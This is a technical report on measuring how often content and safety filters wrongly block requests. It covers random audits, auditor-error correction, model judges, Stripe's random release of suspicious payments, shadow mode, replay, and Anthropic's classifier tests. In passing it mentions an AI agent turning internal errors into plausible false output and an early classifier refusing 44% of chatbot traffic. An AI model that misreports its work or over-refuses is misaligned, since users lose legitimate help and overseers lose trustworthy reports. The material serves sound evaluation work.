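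A more useful outside fact would be the number of violations in all traffic. In the example at the start of this report, the filter blocked 10,000 of a million requests, but only 5,000 requests broke the rules. At most 5,000 of the blocks could have been correct, so at least half were wrong. This conclusion needs no assumption about who appeals, but someone has to measure the number of violations, including those that the filter allowed and nobody reported.

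## How should a random audit be drawn, and how large must it be?

Appeal records leave the share of wrong blocks uncertain because users decide which blocks are reviewed. In a *random audit*, the operator draws blocks at random with known probabilities, and experts review every block drawn, whether or not anyone complained. The resulting estimate still has a margin of error, but a larger sample reduces it.

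### What the lottery replaces

Suppose an operator draws 500 of 98,000 blocks, giving each the same chance of selection. That chance is one in 196, so each reviewed block represents 196 blocks. This is inverse-probability weighting again, except that the operator sets the probability instead of estimating it from recorded features. Users who know they broke no rule may be more likely to appeal, but their blocks are no more likely to be drawn. The missing verdicts are therefore missing at random by construction, and the operator doesn't have to model who appeals. The inspector general's sample of Medicare Advantage denials worked the same way.

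The random draw covers only the blocks on the operator's list. If a system weakens some answers without logging it, those answers cannot be drawn and the audit gives no information about them. Every block in the sample also needs a verdict. Suppose the experts find 20 of the 500 blocks wrong but cannot judge another 50 because the users deleted the conversations. The share of wrong blocks in the sample is then between 4% and 14%. Drawing 50 replacements would only hide the problem, because users who delete conversations may differ from those who don't.

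The operator also has to decide whether to sample blocks or users. One user's script can trigger a thousand nearly identical blocks, so a sample of blocks may contain many copies of a single mistake, which provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated blocks. To estimate how many people it wrongly blocked, the operator should sample users.

### How many blocks to review

If experts find that a fraction *p* of *n* randomly drawn blocks are wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

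*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

The sample size needed depends mostly on how rare the errors are. These figures are approximate:

| True share of wrong blocks | Reviews for a margin of half that share | Reviews for a margin of a fifth of it | Error-free reviews needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 860 | 30 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 15,400 | 96,000 | 3,000 |

For example, 1,500 reviews would typically give an interval from 0.5% to 1.5% if the true share is 1%. Each sample in the second column would contain about 15 wrong blocks, and each sample in the third would contain about 90. Precision depends on the number of errors found, so rarer errors require more reviews.

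The total number of blocks hardly affects how large the sample must be. A sample of 500 is about as precise for 98,000 blocks as for 98 million. The total matters only when the sample is a large share of it, and even a sample of half the blocks gives an interval only about 30% narrower than a sample of the same size from a much larger total.

The last column uses the *rule of three*. If a fraction *p* of blocks are wrong, the chance of finding no error in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An operator that reviews 300 blocks and finds no mistake can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, but not that none are. The usual formula fails here because it gives a margin of zero when the observed error rate is zero.

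Detecting a change in an error rate takes more reviews than measuring the rate once. An operator would need about 5,300 reviews before a change and 5,300 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of wrong blocks fell from 4% to 3%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit of what users see on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. In three policy areas, the audit labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in the rate of violations. Samples this large are practical because a language model does most of the labeling.

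### Joining appeals to an audit

An operator that already reviews every appeal needs to sample only the blocks that nobody appealed. Suppose it makes 100,000 blocks, users appeal 2,000 of them, and reviewers reverse 1,000. Experts then review 500 of the remaining 98,000 and find 20 wrong.

| | Blocks | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
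| Unappealed | 98,000 | 500 | 20 | 3,920 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,500 | 1,020 | 4,920 |

The 20 errors are 4% of the 500 unappealed blocks sampled, which gives an estimated 3,920 errors among all 98,000 unappealed blocks. Adding the 1,000 blocks reversed on appeal gives 4,920 wrong blocks, or 4.9% of the 100,000 total. Pooling the reviews would give 1,020 errors in 2,500, or 41%. That overstates the error rate because the operator reviewed every appealed block but only one in 196 of the others.

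All the sampling error comes from the 500 reviews. The usual formula puts the share of wrong unappealed blocks between 2.3% and 5.7%, so the share for all blocks is between 3.2% and 6.6%. A better interval for rare errors, which extends further above the estimate than below it, puts the share for all blocks between 3.5% and 7.0%. Without the audit, based on the appeal counts alone, that share could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

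The audit also measures the appeal ratio, which appeals alone could not determine. Of the 4,920 wrongly blocked users, 1,000 appealed (20%), compared with 1,000 of the 95,080 rightly blocked users (about 1%). Wrongly blocked users were thus about 19 times as likely to appeal, with an interval from 13 to 27. The operator can use this ratio to interpret its overturn rate between audits, until something changes who appeals.

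Using the appeals improves precision only slightly in this example, because only a fifth of the wrong blocks led to an appeal. A random sample of 500 from all 100,000 blocks would have a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the joint design. The gain would be much larger if most wrongly blocked users appealed.

The two parts of the estimate must use the same standard. Some reversals may be based on new evidence, so the auditors should also re-judge a random sample of the appealed blocks. The operator should close the list of appeals on a fixed date, so that a late appeal doesn't move a block from the unappealed group to the appealed group after the draw.

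In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) work out the statistics of this design for algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. In simulations, an analysis that ignored the unequal chances of review overestimated recall by 13 percentage points on average. Weighting patients to correct for these known chances reduced the bias to about half a point.

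The researchers also tested the design on breast cancer patients at Duke University's hospitals, where staff had read every chart, so the true answers were known. For cancers that returned within three years, the algorithm's recall was 63%. They drew 125 unflagged patients at random, estimated recall, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 66%, so the method was nearly unbiased. But 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%, so a single audit of that size could easily have been off by 15 points. By the study's counts, a sample of 125 would contain only about two missed recurrences on average, and roughly one sample in nine would contain none.

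When a sample contains no errors, Tang and colleagues calculate an exact upper limit on the error rate from the number of records not reviewed. For a large population, this limit is about 3.7/*n*, slightly stricter than the 3/*n* given by the rule of three, because they allow a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the limit instead of 5%.

### Dividing the sample among kinds of block

Operators often divide blocks into groups, or *strata*, and sample each one separately, partly to get an estimate for each group. A company that splits 500 reviews evenly among 20 languages has only 25 for each. If it finds no errors in the 25 reviews for one language, the error rate for that language could still be 11%. An operator that wants a separate estimate for each language or policy area needs a large enough sample from each.

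The US Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement program, which audits unemployment insurance, stratifies denied claims by the reason for denial. States draw separate random samples of denials based on past earnings, on how the person left their last job, and on later problems such as being unavailable for work. They review about 150 denials of each kind a year. If a state found that 10% of one kind were wrong, the margin of error would be nearly five percentage points, so a sample of this size can reveal a serious problem but can't track small changes.

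The other reason to stratify is to get a more precise overall estimate. Suppose 18,000 of the 98,000 unappealed blocks scored just above the filter's threshold and 16% of them are wrong, while the other 80,000 scored well above it and 1.3% are wrong. The overall share of wrong blocks is still 4%.

| How 500 reviews are divided | Borderline blocks | Confident blocks | Margin, in wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
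| No strata | about 92 | about 408 | ±1,680 |
| In proportion to size | 92 | 408 | ±1,610 |
| Neyman allocation | 211 | 289 | ±1,370 |

*Neyman allocation* sets the number of reviews in each group in proportion to the group's size times √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is its error rate. Groups whose verdicts vary more therefore get more reviews for their size. Here it is as precise as about 750 reviews without strata. The operator must then weight the results, counting each borderline block as 85 blocks and each confident one as 277. Without these weights, the estimated error rate would be 7.5%, almost twice the true figure.

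The best division of the sample depends on the error rates the audit is supposed to measure, so the operator has to guess them or run a small pilot. Tang and colleagues tested a rule that used a pilot of 75 charts to decide whether to switch to Neyman allocation, and found no consistent improvement over simple random sampling. Even the ideal allocation, based on the true answers, would have helped only as much as adding 8% to 24% more charts. A bad guess makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every block has a known chance of selection.

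Pinterest gives each item its own probability of being sampled instead of dividing items into a few groups. This probability rises with the item's number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant ensures that items with very low scores can still be drawn. Compared with sampling by views alone, this weighting increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. An audit of blocks would reverse the risk weighting, because the blocks with the lowest risk scores are the most likely to be mistakes.

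Dobi and colleagues also found in simulations that weighting can be too aggressive. Weighting by the score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. An item with a tiny chance of selection counts for a huge number of others if it is drawn, so a single unlikely draw can swing the estimate. Making the score less accurate widened the intervals but left the estimates almost unbiased.

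### When auditors make mistakes

All of these intervals assume that the experts are right. Suppose experts judge 4% of 10,000 audited blocks to be wrong, but they fault 2% of correct blocks and catch only 90% of wrong ones. About 227 of the blocks would actually be wrong. The experts would catch 205 of these and also fault 195 correct blocks, so almost half of the 400 blocks they judged wrong would be correct.

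Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If *m* is the measured share, *f* the fraction of right blocks that auditors fault and *r* the fraction of wrong blocks that they catch, then

true share = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 2.3%.

In the joint example, and taking the appeal verdicts as correct, this lowers the estimate from 4.9% to 3.2%.

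The correction is very sensitive to *f* when errors are rare. If auditors fault 1% of right blocks instead of 2%, the corrected share is 3.4%, and if they fault 3%, it is 1.1%. The catch rate matters less, since lowering *r* from 90% to 70% raises the corrected share only to 2.9%. Measuring an *f* of 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 right blocks with reliable verdicts, six times the size of the audit. Even if the operator knew *f* and *r* exactly, the 500 reviews would only narrow the corrected share to between 0.7% and 4.7%.

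Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the example here, *f* is five times that limit. They also estimate *f* and *r* from a random subsample of the audit itself, because a convenient set of test cases may be easier or harder to judge than the cases that count most in the estimate.

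A remedy that takes less work is to have a second panel re-judge only the blocks that the first auditors judged wrong. In the example, the panel would find about 10 of the 20 correct. It wouldn't catch the wrong blocks that the first auditors accepted, but missing them would lower the estimate only from 2.3% to 2.0%. Pinterest does something similar when an alert signals a sudden rise in violations. Before accepting the rise as real, it has specialists review the items that most influence the estimate.

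### Blinding and shared blind spots

An auditor who knows that the filter blocked a message, and why, may look for whatever triggered the block. The operator can hide the decision, the score and any appeal, and mix blocked cases with allowed ones so that a case's presence in the queue doesn't reveal the decision. TSPA describes a related check called reverse quality sampling, in which a platform sends cases with known answers through its ordinary review process. This can measure *f* and *r*, but only if the planted cases look exactly like the others, which is difficult when reviewers also see a user's history. Planted cases taken from older data may also differ from new ones.

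Blinding doesn't help when the auditor is missing the same information as the filter. A request to probe a network reads the same whether or not the sender has permission, so an auditor who sees only the text will tend to agree with the filter. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove this bias. Auditors need evidence that the filter never had, which in the unemployment audits means contacting claimants and employers as well as reading the file. The same problem arises if a model judge was trained on the same data as the filter. Pinterest keeps its labeling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, and its measurement uses the enforcement models only to decide what to sample.

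Auditors' incentives can matter as much as their information. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, had staff attorneys check a random 5% of its judges' draft decisions. They wrote to the judge about any legal error they found, so that the judge could correct it before the decision went out. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions. They found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the Board. They concluded that the Board's accuracy score was to blame, because achieving a good score conflicted with correcting errors. Although the sample was random, the attorneys who checked it worked for the Board, which wanted a high score.

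### Adding a model judge to a small human sample

A language model can judge every block, but it makes systematic mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small random sample of expert verdicts to measure and remove those mistakes. Suppose a model judges all 98,000 unappealed blocks and calls 6.2% of them wrong. In the audited 500, its verdicts compare with the experts' as follows:

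| | Model: wrong | Model: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Experts: right | 19 | 461 | 480 |
| Total | 35 | 465 | 500 |

The model classified 7% of the sampled blocks as wrong and the experts 4%, so the model overstates the share by three points. Subtracting three points from the model's 6.2% for the full set gives an estimate of 3.2%. This is lower than the experts' 4% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of suspicious blocks than the full set, and using the model's results for the full set corrects for that difference.

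This estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, but it isn't necessarily more precise. In this example, plain PPI makes the interval about 8% wider than the experts' 500 verdicts alone, even though the model flags 80% of wrong blocks and only 4% of right ones. Wrong blocks are so rare that the model's 19 false flags add more noise than its 16 correct ones remove.

A refinement called PPI++ weights the model's verdicts by a factor λ, which depends on how closely they agree with the experts' verdicts. It adds λ × (6.2% − 7%) to the experts' 4%. Here the best λ is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 3.6% and an interval 19% narrower than the experts' alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of expert labels needed falls by about *R*², the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the model explains. *R*² is 0.34 in the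 example, so about 330 expert reviews combined with the model's verdicts would give the same precision as 500 expert reviews alone, a far smaller reduction than the model's apparent accuracy would suggest.

PPI++ can also make estimates worse in small samples, because the operator must estimate λ from the same few expert verdicts. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for data that follow a bell curve, the model helps only if its correlation with the expert exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 expert labels and 0.04 for 500. The threshold for yes-or-no verdicts is harder to calculate but behaves similarly. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues also note that survey statisticians have long used equivalent estimators under other names.

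The model must not be trained on the verdicts later used to check it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that otherwise the model's errors will look too small and the intervals will be too narrow. A simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured the effect with 200 labeled cases. Using the labels alone gave intervals with an average width of 1.15. Adding a predictor fitted to the same labels cut this to 0.43, but the intervals contained the truth only 87% of the time. Fitting the predictor on one part of the labels and checking it on another gave a width of 0.56 and restored coverage to 94%. A badly chosen predictor made the intervals slightly wider than using the labels alone.

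Another approach is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the model's verdicts, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on data from people who had chosen the better of two AI models' answers. Two language models judged the same answers, and the researchers used 10% of the human choices, roughly 40 to 50 in each comparison, to correct the verdicts. Uncorrected verdicts were sometimes so biased that none of their intervals contained the true rate at which people preferred one model. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost useless. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as intended. By the usual formula, though, the 40 to 50 human choices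 alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges, whose accuracy was often close to chance, seem to have added nothing.

Correcting an estimate with old measurements of a judge's error rates can be worse than not correcting it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models judge the answers of two other models to biology questions. One of the two was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler measured a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to both, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimated that the better model was 22 or 33 points less accurate, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. This happened because the judges were much better at assessing one model's answers than the other's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly identified the better model but exaggerated the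 difference. An operator runs the same risk if it reuses last year's measurements of its judge to compare a new filter with an old one.

A judge's accuracy can also vary within a single audit. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice, and that adding predictions can make estimates worse when the model is excellent on most cases but fails on certain kinds. An example would be a judge that works well in English but badly in other languages. Operators can check for this problem by comparing the judge with experts within each stratum.

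### Queues that look for likely errors

Many review systems don't draw cases at random, because they are built to find as many mistakes as possible. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that raise an alarm when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, seems to act unsafely. Across four combinations of monitor and test set, the share of alarms that were false ranged from 39% to 58%, and 239 of the 510 alarms were false overall. The monitors' risk scores could not separate false alarms from real ones.

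The researchers ranked the alarms with *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains a model on known examples of one class and unlabeled cases that could belong to either. The known examples were 40 safe runs for each combination, none of which had set off an alarm. This makes them unrepresentative of the false alarms, which are safe runs that did set one off. The method therefore adjusts the examples to look more like alarms, and avoids treating doubtful alarms as definitely unsafe.

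The ranking worked well as a review queue. Reviewers who checked only the top 5%, or 27 alarms, would have found about 23 false ones on average, compared with 17 using the best existing method. But this means about 85% of the alarms they checked would have been false, while 47% of all alarms were. On a larger test set, about 46% of the top 5% were false, while 16% of all alarms were (638 of 4,054). A company that calculated an error rate from such a queue would overstate it by a factor of nearly two in the first case and nearly three in the second.

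The method also calculates an internal figure of 1% to 2.4% for the share of alarms that resemble the known safe runs. Yan and colleagues state that this is not an estimate of the share of false alarms, and the true values are far higher. Positive-unlabeled learning can estimate such a share if the known examples are a random sample of their class, but that condition fails here. It would also fail if an operator used successful appeals as the known wrong blocks and unappealed blocks as the unlabeled examples, because the people who appealed and won are not a random sample of those wrongly blocked.

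The percentages describe test sets, not working systems. The fall from 47% in one collection to 16% in another suggests that they depend heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe runs, so an operator's own traffic could give a different figure.

An operator that reviews alarms from a ranked queue can still measure the error rate if it also reviews a random sample of the remaining alarms. With the 510 alarms, it could review the top 27, find 23 false, and draw 100 of the other 483 at random. About 45 of those 100 would typically be false, so the operator would estimate about 217 false alarms among the 483 and 240 in all, or 47%. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

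## What would have happened if the filter had decided otherwise?

A random audit works only if experts can tell whether a block was wrong. Sometimes nobody can, because the answer depends on what would have happened next. Fraud comes to light when the cardholder disputes a payment, but if a filter blocks the payment, there is nothing to dispute. A reviewer can only guess whether a suspended account would have sent spam.

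Operators have a similar problem when replacing a filter. They can test the new one on past traffic, but they can't see what would have happened in the cases the old filter blocked. The payments company Stripe had both problems and dealt with them by letting through some of the cases its filter would have blocked.

### Letting some suspicious payments through

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Manapat describes how Stripe scores every payment for fraud risk. In his account, the company trained a model on 2013 data, found that it tested well, and began blocking payments that scored above 50. A year later it trained a second model the same way, which did much worse, both in tests and on live payments. The first model had been blocking the riskiest payments, so their outcomes were missing from the data for the second. Fraudsters also change their methods,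 but Manapat didn't think this explained so large a drop.

The remedy he describes is *random release*. The system picks 5% of the payments it would have blocked, by chance, and lets them through. Manapat illustrates it with made-up figures for a million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Allowed and fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |
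| Allowed and legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Payments that each allowed one represents | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraudulent | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Estimated legitimate | 890,000 | 20,000 |

The wrongful-block share is 20%, because 1,000 of the 5,000 released payments were legitimate. Recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate payments wrongly blocked, is 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%. Stripe's *How we built it* gives a real false positive rate of 0.1% for its fraud filter.

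The calculation uses inverse-probability weighting, with probabilities chosen by the operator. If the system lets case *i* through with probability *pᵢ*, the estimated number of wrong blocks is the sum of 1/*pᵢ* over the released cases that turned out to be harmless. A harmless case has a probability *pᵢ* of entering the sum and counts as 1/*pᵢ* when it does, so on average it counts once. If each release is an independent draw, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ* over all the wrong blocks. In Manapat's example, the variance is 20,000 × 19 = 380,000 and the standard deviation is about 616, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 18,800 to 21,200 wrong blocks.

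For this method to work, the system has to record each release probability when it makes the decision. Analysts then have to wait for outcomes. Stripe left a 60-day gap because a cardholder may take two months to notice a fraud. The cases must also be independent. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking a whole payment session together. Otherwise, people could also exploit the release by retrying. With a 5% chance per attempt, someone who sent the same request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

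Manapat describes the goal as estimating what payments would look like with no blocking at all. Random release shows what would have happened to the payments attempted while the filter was running. This isn't quite the same, because more fraudsters would try if they knew that nothing would stop them.

### Testing a new filter on the old filter's logs

The released cases also make it possible to evaluate a filter that has never run. Statisticians call this *off-policy evaluation*, where a policy is any rule for choosing an action. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the standard estimator as

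*V* = (1/*n*) Σ [*π*(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*) / *μ*(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)] *rᵢ*.

Here *xᵢ* is a logged case, *aᵢ* is what the old system did with it and *rᵢ* is the result. The old system had probability *μ* of taking that action, and the new one would take it with probability *π*. To estimate the fraud that a new filter would let through, an analyst sets *rᵢ* to 1 for each payment that went through and turned out to be fraudulent, and to 0 otherwise. The analyst then gives each payment a weight of zero if the new filter would block it, or one divided by the probability that the old system would allow it if the new filter would allow it too.

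Manapat works through a tiny log of four allowed payments. The old filter blocked scores above 50, apart from the releases.

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

With the threshold at 50, the filter blocks nine units of weight, of which four are legitimate, so the wrongful-block share is 44%. It catches five of the six units of fraud, a recall of 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would lower the wrongful-block share to zero and leave recall at 83%. Lowering it to 40 would reduce the wrongful-block share to 40% and raise recall to 100%. The same arithmetic applies to millions of payments, though the four used here are far too few for a real decision.

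The stricter threshold was easier to test because every payment between 40 and 50 had gone through, so its outcome was already known. An operator that wants to know what it would lose by loosening its filter has no such data unless it lets through some items the filter would block.

Manapat points out that an operator can test any number of candidate filters on one log, whereas a live trial compares only a few at a time. But the more candidates the operator tries, the more likely it is that the best-looking one was lucky on that log. Releases that weren't used to choose the filter would give a fairer estimate of its performance.

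### Spending the releases near the threshold

Each release can do harm, so a risk team might set a budget for it, such as $10,000 a month in fraud from released payments. Manapat recommends spending most of that budget on payments that scored just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and releasing very few that scored near 100.

Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 blocked payments are close to the threshold and 60% of those are legitimate, while 10% of the other 80,000 are. The margins below are for 95% intervals and come from the variance formula above.

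| | Release 5% of all blocks | Release 20% near the threshold and 1% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds let through | 4,000 | 2,320 |
| Margin for the 12,000 wrong blocks near the threshold | ±940 | ±430 |
| Margin for the 8,000 wrong blocks elsewhere | ±760 | ±1,740 |
| Margin for all 20,000 wrong blocks | ±1,210 | ±1,800 |

Concentrating the releases cuts the fraud by 42% and gives a much better estimate for the payments that a slightly looser filter would allow. The operator needs that estimate to decide whether to move its threshold a little. But the total becomes less certain, because the estimate for high-scoring payments depends on a few releases that each count for 100 payments.

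Estimates become unstable when the release probability is too low. Stripe tracked its error rates over a rolling 90-day window, and they changed sharply whenever a released payment that had a very low chance of release entered or left the window. A released payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments. In the example above, releasing one in 10,000 of the 80,000 high-scoring payments would mean about eight releases. About 45% of the time, none of them would be legitimate and the estimate for that group would be zero. Otherwise it would be at least 10,000, although the true number is 8,000.

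Releases near the threshold provide no direct evidence about cases far from it. An analyst who assumed that all blocks were wrong as often as the borderline ones would estimate 60,000 wrong blocks in this example, three times the true number.

The same limit applies to a method that needs no random release. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) compares comments that scored just below a classifier's deletion threshold with comments that scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that comments above the threshold are more likely to be deleted. The paper then compares how often moderators or filters intervened over the next seven days. Because other systems also delete some comments below the threshold and keep some above it, the method divides the jump in later interventions by the jump in the chance of deletion. If crossing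 the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later interventions by 0.05 per comment, each deletion would have prevented 0.1 interventions. This measures how deleting comments at the threshold changes behavior, but not whether those deletions were right or what deleting a far worse comment achieves.

### Cases with no chance of release

If a filter never releases some kind of case, the log can't show what would have happened to it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning* proves that the estimator is off by exactly the expected result of the actions that the old system never took. Suppose Stripe had never released the 40,000 payments with the highest scores, and 2,000 of them were legitimate. The estimate would average 18,000 wrong blocks instead of the true 20,000, no matter how many months of data went into it. Without an assumption about those 40,000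 payments, the true number could be anything from 18,000 to 58,000.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty separately from ordinary sampling error, because the operator can reduce it only by changing what the filter releases.

Most safety filters block everything above a threshold, so none of their decisions are random. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which studies systems that rank items, explains that existing estimators "fail drastically" when the old system never acted at random. It mentions that logs from other settings, such as another country or hospital, could help. A platform with a looser filter in one country could use its logs from there to estimate what would happen to posts it blocks elsewhere, but it would have to assume that users in the two countries behave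 alike.

*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) suggests a more direct solution, which is to give every action some minimum probability from the start. A very small minimum adds little information. In a simulation with ten possible actions, *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) measured the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. For the least informative action, it was 40 with a minimum probability of 0.1%, 222 with 1% and 1,062 with 5%. The average loss from taking worse actions to gather this information rose from 0.040 to 0.199 and then 0.910, roughly in proportion to the effective sample size.

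### When nothing can be released

Stripe could put a price on released fraud, but an operator can't do that for nerve agent instructions or images of child abuse, where a single release could do irreparable harm. Even a release rate of one in a thousand would mean answering ten of every 10,000 genuine requests for such material. Operators in these areas have three main substitutes for release, which address different parts of the question.

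A new filter can run in *shadow mode*, where it records a verdict on live traffic but blocks nothing. Users get the same answers they would have gotten without it, so the operator can compare its verdicts with what followed. This is possible only before launch, or while the new filter runs alongside a looser one. If the existing filter blocks a request, the operator can't see what would have happened otherwise.

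Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tested a detector in shadow mode before switching it on. The detector looks for cases in which an AI agent turns an internal error into plausible but false output. It isn't a safety filter, but the same procedure can be used for one. Wu wrote down the conditions for switching it on before looking at the results. The first shadow run revealed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days were clean. The detector then ran live for 12 days and flagged nothing. With no flags to check, Wu reported its precision as "undefined" instead of counting the result as a success.

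That was a sensible choice. In tests on past incidents, the detector had caught none of the four kinds of failure it wasn't built to recognize, so a lack of alerts could easily mean it was missing failures. It had raised no false alarms in four clean cases, but with so few cases the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 53%. During development, Wu had also found that the code for running the detector live was silently doing nothing. An operator can guard against this by planting a few known violations in the traffic and checking that the filter flags them.

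Shadow mode also can't show how people react to a block. A blocked user may rephrase the question, give up or leave for a competitor, and an attacker may learn from the block what to disguise. A conversation that triggers the filter five times in shadow mode might have ended after the first block.

The second substitute is to produce the blocked answer offline. The model completes the request in a closed system, and only authorized reviewers see the result. They can then judge whether the answer contained anything dangerous, which is often easier than judging the request. This does not work for material that is harmful to produce at all, such as images of child abuse. Reviewers also cannot see what the user would have done with the answer. A request for a harmless protocol might have been the first of 20 questions, and if an AI agent was using software tools, its next step would have depended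 on results it never received.

The third is *replay*, in which the operator runs stored traffic through the new filter. Suppose a replay of a million requests gives these results, and experts judge random samples of the two groups on which the filters disagree:

| | Requests | Estimated acceptable | Estimated violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters block | 3,500 | not reviewed | not reviewed |
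| Only the old filter blocks | 6,500 | 5,200 | 1,300 |
| Only the new filter blocks | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Both filters allow | 989,500 | not reviewed | not reviewed |

Switching to the new filter would remove 5,200 wrong blocks and add 200, a net reduction of 5,000. The new filter would also let through 1,300 violations that the old one caught and catch 300 that the old one missed, a net increase of 1,000 misses. The experts don't have to review the other 993,000 requests, because both filters treat them the same. Reviewing only the disagreements gives the change in errors, but not either filter's total.

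Replay works best on the first message of a conversation. Users react when a filter blocks something, so the log after a block may differ from the conversation the new filter would have seen. If the filter also reads the model's answers, the operator has to generate the missing ones offline first. Operators may also delete stored traffic quickly. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and then deletes it in almost all cases, so by August it would normally have deleted the traffic from the June launch.

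An operator may also be able to lift blocks for users it trusts. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters. If it ran those filters in shadow mode on the researchers' traffic, they would probably flag mostly legitimate work. The results would show which kinds of research the filters obstruct, but not the filters' error rate for other users.

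### What Anthropic measured in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has used replay and shadow mode on its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and prohibited topics, called a constitution. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, which would have made it unusable. The researchers then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the site. The model refused about 19 more of these conversations with the classifiers than without them, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

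Anthropic described this increase as not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have had an effect. Both systems received the same 5,000 conversations, and adding a filter should rarely remove a refusal, so checking the extra refusals individually would reveal more than comparing the two averages.

The 0.38 points is also not strictly an error rate, because some of those conversations could have broken the rules. Anthropic later summarized it as an increase in refusals of "harmless queries", which is a reasonable approximation, since few people in a random sample of chatbot users ask about chemical weapons. The extra wrong blocks can't greatly outnumber the extra blocks, so a very low block rate guarantees a low false positive rate. But a low block rate is compatible with any wrongful-block share, and perhaps all 19 of the extra refusals were mistakes.

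Sharma and colleagues also tested the classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from ordinary chatbot users and academic question sets. False positives rose more noticeably for these questions than for general traffic. The average over all conversations therefore understates how much the filter affects people who ask about chemistry.

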